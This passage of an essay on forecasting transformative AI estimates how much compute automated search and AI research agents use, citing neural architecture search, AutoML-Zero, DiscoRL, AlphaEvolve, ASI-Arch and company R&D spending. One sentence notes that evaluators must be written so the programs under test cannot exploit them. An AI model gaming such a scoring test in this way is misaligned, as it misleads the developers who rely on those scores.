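This reply works for Karnofsky's purpose, because research can make an upper bound unnecessarily high without making it wrong. But Yudkowsky questioned the bound itself, because a design that cannot produce intelligence will fail with any amount of compute. He suspected that models like GPT-3 would level off not far above GPT-3's abilities. Progress since then counts against that guess, and according to Astral Codex Ten, there is no sign so far of the paradigm change he expected. His objection still applies to the evolution anchor, where it resembles Lin's point about the space of possible brains.

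The two mostly agree that the true requirement is lower than the evolution total. They disagree about whether a forecaster can learn much from an upper limit without knowing how far below it the true requirement lies. The limit is informative for somebody who had assumed that AI was centuries away, but much less useful for choosing between 2030 and 2040.

### One large run instead of millions of small ones

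AI researcher Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) compares how evolution and AI companies divide their compute. The essay is about a predicted sudden jump in AI abilities, but the comparison is also relevant to the search multiplier.

If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Evolution takes one step in that time, and almost everything the animal learned is lost when it dies. Humans partly escaped this loss through culture. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns survives, culture accumulates knowledge about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution does.

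AI developers have no reason to copy this arrangement. According to Pope, the best known way to turn a fixed amount of compute into ability is to train one large model, guided by scaling laws, which are measured relationships between compute and performance. Splitting the same compute among millions of tiny models with slightly different designs would give worse results. Developers can first tune the training process on a few small models. OpenAI reported that it predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute.

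Pope doubted that all the compute OpenAI used to tune GPT-4 came to as much as the final run, which would put the search multiplier below 2. This was a guess, and it leaves out the earlier research that produced the basic design. Adding the previous generations of models makes surprisingly little difference. If one leading run takes place each year and each uses 3.6 times as much compute as the last, all the earlier runs together come to:

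1/3.6 + 1/3.6² + 1/3.6³ + … = 0.38 of the latest run

Pope's comparison is the most direct support for the claim that research replaces outer-loop compute, because it concerns how developers use their computers. But developers choose one large run because they already have a design that improves with scale. If that design stopped improving, they would have to search again, and nobody knows how many trials finding a successor would take.

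### Research by trial and error

The case for replacement is stronger the more often researchers know what will work before they try it. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested this by asking experts which of two competing ideas from published AI papers had done better on several benchmarks. They recruited 25 experts and took the majority view of five of them on each of 45 pairs. The majority view was right on 22 pairs, or 48.9%, slightly below chance.

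This probably understates what experts know. With only 45 pairs, their true accuracy could easily be 60%. They spent about nine minutes on each judgment, and Wen and colleagues call the pairs challenging. The ideas had also been good enough to appear in a published comparison, so the test left out the many bad ones that researchers reject without running an experiment. Even so, the result suggests that once the obvious failures are gone, researchers often have to run the experiment to find out which idea is better.

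After training on 6,000 earlier pairs, a language model chose correctly in 77% of the full set of 1,585 test pairs, up from about half before this training. In the terms of Byrnes's argument, a forecast that is right 77% of the time gives about 0.22 bits, or about a fifth of the one bit gained by running the comparison. The model had also learned to forecast from the results of experiments that other people had already run and paid for.

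More recent models can predict some results without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) gave five models the code for small machine learning programs, along with proposed changes, and asked what score each change would produce. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of 269 changes, and its predictions explained about half of the variation in the results. Its predictions were very good for a task about toxic comments and much worse for one about identifying dog breeds.

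Bansal and colleagues calculate that the idea the model ranked highest would improve on the average idea by about 70% as much as the best idea would. If there are 100 ideas whose quality follows a bell curve, running only the model's top-ranked idea is about as good as running 16 at random and keeping the best, so the predictions save roughly 15 of every 16 runs. The saving may be smaller in ordinary research, because half of the ideas were meant to lower the score, and harmful changes may be easier to recognise than small improvements. The tasks were also tiny compared with training a leading language model.

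Both studies support the claim that research reduces outer-loop compute. Good judgment can eliminate many trials, but neither people nor models are accurate enough to eliminate them all.

### Structure that nobody has copied

Evolution may also have found things that researchers still lack. One commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that most human brains share hundreds of distinct regions. The commenter expected training to produce comparable structure in an AI system, with people specifying at most a few large modules.

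Byrnes agreed that somebody or something has to supply the connections between regions. He guessed that describing them would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand bits, but not millions. Some could come from studies of brain anatomy, some from automated search, and some from people working out a sensible arrangement. At 60 bits a decade, a search with full-length trials would need 167 years to find 1,000 bits. With 1,000 trials in parallel, it would need about 17 years and 100,000 runs. At the raw lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP per run, those runs would use 10^29 FLOP, ten times Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor.

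Even if Byrnes's low guess is right, people would have to get most of the structure from brain research, theory or short trials. If the true number is in the millions, his case for replacement is much weaker, unless training alone can produce the structure.

Evolution's slowness doesn't prove that the missing structure is large. Byrnes suggests that part of the delay came from culture, since early humans gained little from sharing ideas or listening for them when nobody else did either. Developers can start a new system with everything people have written down.

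### Two readings of scaling

Simple methods have worked very well at large scale, and both sides can use this as evidence. Byrnes saw GPT-3 as proof that a learning algorithm people understand can acquire a great deal of common sense with a very simple objective. On this reading, researchers found a short design without anything like an evolutionary search.

A critic of the essay cited Richard Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", the argument that general methods that make good use of more compute eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. The critic reasoned that if people keep handing design work to automated search, they may hand over the learning algorithm as well. Byrnes replied that all the successes in Sutton's essay are learning algorithms that people wrote. He counted the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, as another human invention.

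Both readings leave out where the search took place. Gradient descent, rather than a programmer, produced GPT-3's in-context learning, so the outer algorithm did some of the lead designer's work. Byrnes did not think this would be enough for AGI, because he doubted that a model could keep building new ideas on top of one another without changing its weights. He called this the weakest part of his case, and commenters suggested that a model could store what it learned in an external memory. Earlier in 2026, Astral Codex Ten described leading models as handling tasks that take people hours, approaching a full day. A model's weights normally stay fixed during such tasks, so his doubt looks less justified than it did in 2021.

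If this is how transformative AI arrives, researchers will have moved much of the search into the training run. The search multiplier could then stay small while the final run became very large. One of the commenters raised their rough estimate for a fully automated approach from about 10^28 operations to about 10^33 because of weak progress in training models to learn, though they still expected the approach to be possible. A forecaster who counted only separate trials would miss the extra compute in the training run.

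### What a year of research is worth

Yudkowsky describes the date of AGI as depending on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, but they have no good measure of the second and know almost nothing about the third. In this picture, research takes years to produce knowledge, and that knowledge reduces the computing power needed.

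Algorithmic progress gives a rough measure of how much compute human research saves. Astral Codex Ten reports that better algorithms have made each unit of training compute about three times as effective every year, whereas Cotra assumed an annual improvement of about 30%. Reducing the compute needed by a factor of ten takes 2.1 years of research at the faster rate and nearly nine years at Cotra's.

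The rate can't apply to every discovery. Yudkowsky points out that if the compute requirement halved every two to three years, developers in 2021 could have matched any AI system of that year with the methods of 2006 and about fifty times as much compute. He finds this absurd, because in 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with many layers. A forecaster can extend the trend for ideas that save a predictable amount of compute. Other ideas make possible what no affordable amount of compute could have achieved before, and for those a forecaster can only estimate the number of years they will take, with a wide range.

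Researchers achieved the threefold yearly gain while running experiments on a growing supply of chips, so some of the progress that seems to come from time also comes from compute. How much progress they would have made with fewer experiments depends on how well labour can substitute for compute.

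## What automated search for architectures and algorithms has cost and found

A program can run part of the outer loop by repeatedly proposing a design, training a model that uses it, scoring the model, and using the score to make better proposals. Researchers usually record how many chips such a search used and for how long, so forecasters can measure its compute instead of inferring it from worms or genomes. The searches also test a claim in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* that people, rather than automated search, invented every well-known learning algorithm.

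### Neural architecture search

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used this loop to design networks that recognise images. A small network called the controller chooses the settings for each layer, such as the height, width and number of the filters that scan the image, and which earlier layers feed into that layer. A program builds a network with these settings and trains it from scratch on 45,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. It then measures the network's accuracy on another 5,000 photographs and adjusts the controller to make choices that led to high accuracy more likely.

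Each of the three filter settings had four options. Specifying these settings and the connections between layers for a 15-layer network takes about 195 bits, so there are about 10^58 possible networks. The search trained 12,800 of these, using up to 800 GPUs at once, each training one network at a time. The best design misclassified 3.65% of the test photographs, close to the 3.46% for the best human design listed at the time.

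*Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) reports that Zoph and Le's search used 800 GPUs for 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, says the search took two weeks, but the 2017 figure is probably more accurate because Zoph and Le both worked on that paper. The 2017 figure implies an average of about 42 GPU-hours per candidate. Even if training the final network took ten times as much compute as a typical trial, the search multiplier would be about 1,300.

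In the 2017 paper, Zoph and colleagues reduced the compute needed for the search by laying out the network themselves as a stack of identical modules and using the controller to design only the module. This search used 500 faster GPUs for four days, or 2,000 GPU-days. When they stacked more copies of the module and trained the result on ImageNet, a much larger collection of images, it scored 82.7%, 1.2 percentage points above the best published human design. Researchers dispute how much of a search's compute to count toward each model that reuses the result. However, modules chosen at random did only slightly worse than the controller's in tests on CIFAR-10, so much of the success came from the list of options, which people had compiled from operations that already worked well.

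### Sharing weights between candidates

These searches spent most of their compute training each candidate to measure its accuracy, then discarded its weights. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) avoided this by putting all candidates inside one large network. Each candidate is a path through that network, and candidates that use the same operation in the same place share its weights.

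The program alternates between two phases. In the first, it trains the shared weights on a full pass through the data, using paths that the controller picks. In the second, it holds the weights fixed and trains the controller on how well different paths score. A new path starts with weights already trained on earlier paths, so the program can score it on a single small batch of images.

The search by Pham and colleagues took less than 16 hours on one GPU. They compare this with 32,400 to 43,200 GPU-hours for the 2017 search, which is at least 2,000 times as much (they claim more than 1,000). Their best design had a 2.89% error rate on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.65% for the 2017 design.

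A search that had needed thousands of training runs now took about as much compute as training one network. A candidate's score with shared weights only approximates its score after training on its own, so Pham and colleagues retrained their chosen design from scratch. Sharing also requires candidates that overlap, so it suits choosing between layers better than choosing between learning rules. Still, the GPU time needed for a comparable search fell more than 30,000-fold between 2016 and 2018, partly because GPUs improved. A forecaster who had treated the 2016 search multiplier as inherent to the problem would have been badly wrong within two years.

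### Learning algorithms from basic operations

Architecture search does not change the learning algorithm, since every candidate learns by gradient descent. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) searched for the algorithm itself. Each candidate was a short program with three parts, which set up the memory, made a prediction, and learned from the correct answer. The program could use 65 operations from roughly high-school mathematics, such as multiplying a vector by a number, but no derivatives or concepts from machine learning.

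The search started with empty programs and worked like natural selection. In each cycle, it picked about ten programs at random, copied the best one with a small random change, and deleted the oldest program in the population. Good programs were so rare that, even with a much smaller set of operations, only one random program in ten million matched a standard method at fitting a straight-line relationship.

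In one experiment, the search was given data labelled by small neural networks and only the operations that such networks need. It rediscovered backpropagation, the method for working out how each weight in a layered network contributed to the error, as part of a 14-instruction program. Other runs, with the full set of operations and simplified CIFAR-10 photographs, found several techniques that researchers already used, including adding noise to the input and combining the weights from different stages of training. When Real and colleagues allowed only a short training time, all 30 runs produced a learning rate that shrinks during training, compared with 3 of 30 when training lasted longer.

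The best program also worked on full-size photographs. It told two kinds of object apart 84.1% of the time, compared with 82.2% for a two-layer network designed by people. That network was a weak baseline, however. The programs could not express convolution, the standard operation for images, so they could not match the best networks of 2020.

The main experiments each ran on about 10,000 processor cores for five days. At the reported speed of 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second on each core, one experiment went through at least 10^13 programs. If a core performs 10^10 FLOP/s, each experiment used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-3.

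Byrnes had argued that an automatic search would learn too little because each trial would take months. In this search, each trial took less than a thousandth of a second, so a great many could be wasted. The result supports his argument as much as it challenges it. A nearly blind search can find a learning algorithm when tiny tasks are enough to tell good algorithms from bad ones, but this one found only algorithms that people already had.

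### A discovered rule for reinforcement learning

The most successful searches for learning rules have been in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns from rewards, such as points in a game. In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021) started from scratch and rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard method in which an agent uses a later prediction to correct an earlier one. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) used toy problems to find a learning rule that also worked reasonably well on Atari video games.

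In a *Nature* paper, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) scaled up this approach. Their rule, DiscoRL, is itself a neural network. It takes in an agent's predictions and rewards and outputs targets, and gradient descent moves the agent's behaviour towards them. The rule starts with random weights, so its targets are useless at first. Many agents learn from it at once, each in its own game, while the search calculates how a small change to the rule would have affected their rewards. Each trial therefore yields a gradient for the rule as well as a score.

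Oh and colleagues discovered one version of the rule on 57 Atari games and another on 103 games and simulated worlds. They report that the rule matched or beat the best human-designed methods on several benchmarks, including games not used in the search. It also worked for agents with many more parameters and much more data than those in the search, and it improved as they added more games.

Gaspard (2026) reports in *GREMLIN* that the larger search used 2,048 cores of Google's TPUv3 chips for 60 hours. Each core peaks at about 6 × 10^13 FLOP/s, so the search used no more than 3 × 10^22 FLOP. That limit is about a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-3, which a more exact count puts at roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

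Gaspard also tested the rule on six tasks with small agents. The rule did better than DQN, a human-designed algorithm from 2015, on two tasks and worse on four. These agents were much simpler than those in the original search and read compact numerical data instead of images, so the comparison is a hard test of how widely the rule applies. Gaspard's own search used randomly generated games and took about 616 GPU-hours. It produced a rule that did worse than DQN on all six tasks.

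### Language models that propose the designs

The earlier searches began with little or no knowledge of what might work. In newer systems, a language model trained on a great deal of code and research proposes the changes. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which Gemini models suggest changes to a program, automatic tests score the changed versions, and the best ones go into the prompts for the next round.

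AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used throughout Gemini's training. This made the operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%, so the operation must have taken up about 5% of the total. AlphaEvolve also found a rule for scheduling jobs that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.

Google DeepMind did not say how much compute the search used. If a leading run takes 4 × 10^26 FLOP, a 1% saving is 4 × 10^24 FLOP, over a hundred times the upper estimate for the DiscoRL search. A search could therefore be quite large and still use less compute than it saves in one run. The result was also sure to hold at scale, because the new code performs the same multiplication as the old code, only faster.

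Testing the proposed programs can take much of the time and compute in such a search. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that running the evaluator is often the bottleneck, and that people first have to write an evaluator that the programs cannot exploit. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), processor time for testing grows in proportion to the number of language model calls. One version of AlphaEvolve limited each test to 1,000 seconds. At that limit, testing 100,000 proposals could take up to about three years of processor time.

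Architectures are harder to test because each one needs a training run. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system built to search for better forms of linear attention. An ordinary transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier tokens instead, so its computation grows in proportion to the length.

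ASI-Arch tested its designs in stages, which makes it possible to estimate a search multiplier. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so each stage can be expressed in full-length runs of the largest size:

| Stage | Models trained | Parameters | Tokens | Equivalent full-length runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 1,773 | 20 million | 1 billion | 1.8 |
| First check | About 150 | 340 million | 1 billion | 2.6 |
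| Final check | 5 | 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 5 |

The multiplier is about 9.4, and more than half of it comes from training five finalists instead of one. The table understates the resources the small trials used. Exploration took about 10,000 of the project's 20,000 GPU-hours but accounts for only a fifth of the computation by this count. Very small models probably leave much of a GPU idle, and testing them also takes time.

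The best of the five designs scored 0.97 percentage points higher on average than DeltaNet, the human-designed starting point. Mamba2, a strong human-designed competitor, was 0.34 points ahead of DeltaNet. Another of the five designs was only 0.07 points ahead of DeltaNet, so success at a small scale did not guarantee a substantial gain at a larger one. Xu and colleagues also asked a language model to trace where the design ideas came from, and it attributed about half to the human research papers they supplied.

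### Fewer and better trials in 2026

*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) used far fewer trials to search for the same kind of design. Its 16 agents all ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but their instructions gave them different scientific backgrounds, such as signal filtering or dynamical systems. Each agent kept private notes and could read everyone's results. Other agents reviewed each proposal before any training, and the program gave more turns to agents whose recent ideas had worked.

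The team went through 80 rounds and trained 63 designs with 150 million parameters. The best design adds a small second memory for information relevant throughout the text, and updates it before the main memory. One agent introduced the extra memory, and another adjusted how the network corrects it. A later version updated the two memories in the wrong order, which made retrieval worse, and an agent used that failure to work out the right order.

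Liu and colleagues then trained the design with 1.3 billion parameters, using about 58 times as much compute as one trial. The 63 trials used about as much compute as 1.1 full-length runs, so the search multiplier was about 2.1, leaving out the agents' computation and some comparison searches. The larger model beat its human-designed predecessor, Gated DeltaNet-2, in every category. At this size, the design's lead on artificial retrieval tasks shrank from 4 percentage points to 0.4, but on common-sense questions it went from 0.3 points behind to 1.9 ahead.

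The gain persisted at 1.3 billion parameters, but the result at 150 million predicted its size poorly. Leading models are much larger, and nobody has shown that these designs help them. Liu and colleagues found that the search's own combined score was only about half as high when the agents had no special backgrounds. But they ran each version only once, so chance may explain part of the difference.

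*ASI-Evolve* (2026) applies the same approach to training data and training algorithms as well as architectures. In this kind of system, language models can write new code instead of choosing from a menu, but people still decide a great deal in advance:

| Search | What people fixed in advance | How far the result held |
|---|---|---|
| Image modules (2017) | Overall layout, list of operations, gradient descent | From small photographs to ImageNet |
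| AutoML-Zero | Three-part program, 65 operations, practice tasks | From simplified to full-size photographs, against a weak opponent |
| DiscoRL | Structure of the agents, inputs and outputs of the rule, training games | On new games and larger agents, with mixed results in Gaspard's small test |
| AlphaEvolve | The code to improve and the test that scores it | In the training of Gemini itself |
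| ASI-Arch | Starting network, data, scoring method, about 100 papers to draw on | From 20 million to 1.3 billion parameters, though barely for one finalist |
| GPT-6 Astra team | Depth and width of the network, data, training settings, scoring method | From 150 million to 1.3 billion parameters |

### Has a search produced a widely used learning algorithm?

Byrnes wrote in 2021 that the searches he knew of only adjusted settings inside human-designed algorithms, and that any exceptions had not led to state-of-the-art results. DiscoRL is now an exception, and people have to study the rule it found to learn what it does, much as Byrnes imagined when he described an outer algorithm as the lead designer. But its strong benchmark results do not mean the rule is widely used, and people still chose the rule's inputs and what it could change.

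The other results weaken his claim less. AutoML-Zero mostly rediscovered methods that people had invented long before. AlphaEvolve's result is used on a very large scale, but it is a faster way to multiply rather than a learning method. Architecture search falls outside his claim because it only adjusts settings.

Lion, a rule for turning gradients into weight changes that Google researchers found by automated program search in 2023, is probably the clearest counterexample. Some developers have trained models with it, although Adam, which people designed, is far more common. It therefore seems safer to say that automated search has produced very few of the learning algorithms in use than to say it has produced none.

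This record is less useful for forecasting the next few years than for describing the past, because most of these searches began with blind or nearly blind proposals. GPT-6 Astra needed about a twenty-eighth as many trials as ASI-Arch to find a good design for the same component. The two projects used different baselines and tests, so the ratio is rough, but it suggests that better proposals can replace a lot of trial compute.

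### When the researchers are also programs

A human researcher's thinking adds nothing to a total measured in FLOP. When an AI agent does the same thinking, its computation belongs to the outer loop, because the developer spends it on finding a design. With A for the agents' own compute, the total for n trials and a final run becomes:

total compute = C × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ) + A + C

The size of A depends on how many tokens the agents process. A language model performs about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion active parameters uses 2 × 10^20 FLOP to process a billion tokens. That is nearly a third of the compute for the 1.3-billion-parameter run by Liu and colleagues. It is negligible next to a leading run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP, which the agents would match only by processing two million times as many tokens. Running the agents can therefore take a large share of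 the compute in small experiments while adding little to the search multiplier of a leading model, unless a company runs them in enormous numbers.

Agents can also use up compute without making much progress. In 2026, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues described a search in which AI agents edit their own code. When the evaluator stayed the same, the search eventually stalled, because all the surviving agents scored about equally well and further trials gave almost no information about which was best. Periodically replacing the evaluator with a better one helped. After a search of 45 million tokens, one agent that wrote research papers had an average acceptance rate of 38.8% from a panel of AI reviewers, compared with 21.8% for an agent found with a fixed evaluator. But a search about five times as long raised the rate only to 40.5%.

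Nearly all the cost came from evaluating agents rather than proposing edits. For a paper-reviewing task, Iacob and colleagues kept a leading model for the edits and used a cheaper one for the agents under test, which cut the search cost thirteenfold with little loss of performance. So a developer may be able to reduce A considerably by using expensive models only where judgment matters most.

Leading models are now good at much of this work. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports that they usually match or beat the skilled people tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, and the length that models complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and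 METR also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score.

Success on such tasks has not clearly made AI development faster. According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, an October 2026 article in Decrypt, Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. If the other 12% would have taken average human effort per change, automating them completely would let the same staff finish only about 14% more changes. AI may also speed up work on the remaining 88%, but as of October the company's index of AI capabilities had still risen at a steady rate.

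*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, in The News International, reports that in an interview published on 29 November, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. His assessment seems more favourable than the October report's, but the two do not necessarily contradict each other. AI could be doing a large share of the work that keeps progress steady, especially if each further improvement is harder to find. The October report is better evidence about the overall pace because it draws on a measured trend, whereas Kavukcuoglu was assessing causes.

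Total compute depends partly on whether agents mainly improve the choice of experiments or increase their number. The GPT-6 Astra team used only 63 training runs, but a company with thousands of agents will have many more ideas that seem worth testing, and each test needs chips.

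## How much AI companies spend on experiments and on final training runs

AI companies rarely publish how much compute they use for such tests, but Epoch AI has estimated three companies' total spending on research and development (R&D) compute and the part that went to *final training runs*, the runs that produce released models. A final run includes pretraining and post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to follow instructions and solve problems. The rest is *research compute*, used for trial runs, data generation and models the company never releases. R&D compute excludes inference, which is running finished models for users.

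### OpenAI's $5 billion

Epoch AI began with figures that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024 and that journalists later reported. The figures, which include a projection for the last quarter of the year, were $3 billion for training compute in 2024, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute whose cost OpenAI spreads over several years. Epoch AI assumed a two-year period, which implies $2 billion of research spending in 2024. Nobody outside the company knows how it distinguishes training from research, so Epoch AI added the two to get about $5 billion.

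The largest final run was for the language model GPT-4.5. Epoch AI had better evidence about the data centre than about the number of FLOP, partly from satellite images, so it estimated the cost from the number of chips, the length of the run and the rental price. It allowed for 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Middle values for all three give:

63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 = about $390 million

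Using the lowest value for all three quantities gives a cost of $130 million, and using the highest gives $1.2 billion, but Epoch AI is unlikely to have been that wrong about all three in the same direction. If the errors are independent, there is about an 80% chance that the run cost between $200 million and $750 million.

OpenAI's other releases in the period, such as GPT-4o and the video generator Sora Turbo, probably add about $100 million. All the final runs together therefore cost about $500 million, or a tenth of R&D compute spending. With the uncertainty about GPT-4.5 included, the share could easily be anywhere from 6% to 17%.

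### Turning FLOP into dollars

For most other models, Epoch AI estimates the FLOP in the training run and converts them into a rental bill:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the speed the manufacturer advertises. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed a run achieves, which is below one because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. Multiplying peak speed by utilisation and by the 3,600 seconds in an hour gives the FLOP that one chip completes per hour.

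Denain and Wu (2026) applied this formula to two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They assumed Nvidia H800 chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, a utilisation of 15% to 35% in pretraining, and the same price range as for GPT-4.5. With middle values, a chip completes about 8 × 10^17 FLOP per hour, and a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $26 million. High utilisation and cheap chips reduce that to $12 million, while low utilisation and expensive chips raise it to $56 million. The cost estimate can therefore vary almost fivefold even when the FLOP count is exact.

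Reinforcement learning, which developers use in post-training, costs more per FLOP than pretraining because the model has to generate long answers before it can learn from them, and generation uses chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu give a utilisation range of 5% to 20% for this stage in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix. Each FLOP costs a little over twice as much as in pretraining at the middle of the first range, and about seven times as much at the middle of the second.

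To combine these uncertainties, Denain and Wu ran the calculation 50,000 times with inputs drawn at random from their ranges. In each run they used the same price and utilisation for every model, reasoning that both depend mostly on market conditions at the time. Errors in these two inputs therefore don't average out across a company's models.

### Matching spending to releases

MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Their listing documents don't break out spending on final training runs, but both companies have published most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate the cost of those runs and compare it with the total.

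A company pays for a model's compute months before releasing it, so Denain and Wu matched each year of spending to the models released in a year starting one quarter later. For MiniMax, they compared spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models it released in 2025. When a company released both a base model and a fine-tuned version, they counted the base model's training only once.

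A one-quarter delay is a reasonable guess, but spending can change quickly. Denain and Wu report $216 million of R&D compute at Z.ai for the year to June 2025, while Epoch AI's breakdown of company expenses gives $183 million for the second half of that period alone, leaving only $33 million for the first half. A delay of two quarters instead of one would match different models to the same spending and could change the share considerably. For MiniMax, one analysis gives $141 million for four quarters and the other gives $142 million for the last three of them, so the true total for the year may be somewhat higher.

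The $216 million covers only compute that Z.ai bought from other companies. Z.ai also owns some hardware, and including its cost would lower the share that went to final runs.

The share of MiniMax's research spending that went to final training runs depends heavily on the cost of one model, the video generator Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that it cost $18 million to train, with a 90% interval from $5 million to $51 million. If the other final runs together cost about $17 million, the share rises from 16% to 48% across that interval. Leaving all Hailuo models out of the final-run costs gives a share of 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. Denain and Wu regard this as a lower bound because the research spending still includes work on Hailuo.

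### Search multipliers from company accounts

Dividing R&D compute by the part that went to final runs gives an approximate search multiplier. The last column shows how the multiplier would change if experiments got half as many FLOP from each dollar as final runs do:

| Company | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Search multiplier in dollars | Search multiplier in FLOP, if experiments are half as efficient |
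|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 | 5.7 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 | 4.6 |

The last column matters because forecasts are measured in FLOP, whereas Denain and Wu warn that their shares measure spending. Experiments leave chips idle between runs, and some jobs crash or need debugging, while engineers work much harder to keep the chips busy during a final run. No company has published the utilisation of its experiments, so the factor of two is only an illustration, but the correction almost certainly lowers the multiplier.

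These are also averages over several final runs, whereas the search multiplier is defined for one full-length run. If all of OpenAI's 2024 R&D compute counts towards GPT-4.5 alone, the multiplier is about 13. The difference is small because GPT-4.5 accounted for most of the final-run spending.

A larger problem is that much of the remaining money may not have paid for search. Some of it paid for *synthetic data*, text that one model writes for another to learn from. A model can't be trained without its data, so a forecaster could reasonably count this as part of the inner loop. Some paid for models the company trained but never released, which may have been failed designs or products it dropped for commercial reasons. Some of the research in any year is also for models that will come out much later. If half of OpenAI's remainder was search in the strict sense, and experiments were half as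 efficient as final runs, the multiplier would be about 3.4.

Synthetic data also makes it harder to define a single training run. Suppose a developer spends $400 million training a large model, uses it to generate data, and then spends $40 million training a small model on that data. With R&D spending of $5 billion, the multiplier is 125 if only the small model's run counts as the final run, but about 11 if both runs count. Total spending is the same either way, so a forecaster should be more confident in the total than in the split between experiments and final training runs.

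MiniMax's multiplier may be lower partly because it learned from leading companies without repeating their experiments, but Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle this.

### Earlier years and other companies

One year of a company's spending leaves out the earlier research its models depend on, but compute grows so fast that the missing years add little. As with the earlier sum over leading training runs, if search compute grows by a factor of g each year, all the earlier years together come to 1/(g − 1) of the latest year. With growth of 3.6 times a year, this is 38%, which would raise OpenAI's multiplier from about 10 to 14, or by about a seventh of an order of magnitude. At the same growth rate, a company ten years earlier would have used about 1/366,000 as much compute. Even a thousand such companies together would have used less than 1% as much in that year as one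 company does now.

The result depends on g, the factor by which spending grows each year. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that spending grows 4x per year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. At those rates, spending in all earlier years would total 33% of the latest year's spending at Anthropic and 50% at OpenAI. But those rates include inference. OpenAI's R&D spending grew more slowly, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. At that rate, earlier years would total 125% of the latest year's spending, and the multiplier would be about 23.

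But computation grows faster than spending because a dollar buys more of it each year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity more than quadrupled during 2025, from the equivalent of 386,000 H100 chips to about 1.7 million. The share that went to R&D fell from about three-quarters in 2024 to roughly half. R&D computation therefore appears to have about tripled, so 50% is probably a better estimate than 125%.

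Other companies' research matters too, because ideas spread through publications, rumours and staff who change jobs. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 28% of the combined computing capacity of the five leading developers in the explorer, the others being Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. If the others divided their compute as OpenAI did in 2024, and all their R&D counted towards OpenAI's final runs, the multiplier would be about 37, or about 50 with the earlier years included. These figures are a rough ceiling on how much compute the missing history could add. They are far too high to be estimates, since companies keep many results secret and probably repeat one another's experiments.

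These FLOP totals include only computation, not human thought. The decades of work behind today's methods took a great deal of thought but very little compute by current standards.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

A company's total R&D compute can grow even when its final training run gets smaller. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search. Over roughly the same period, OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose to the projected $9 billion, so it probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than to develop GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

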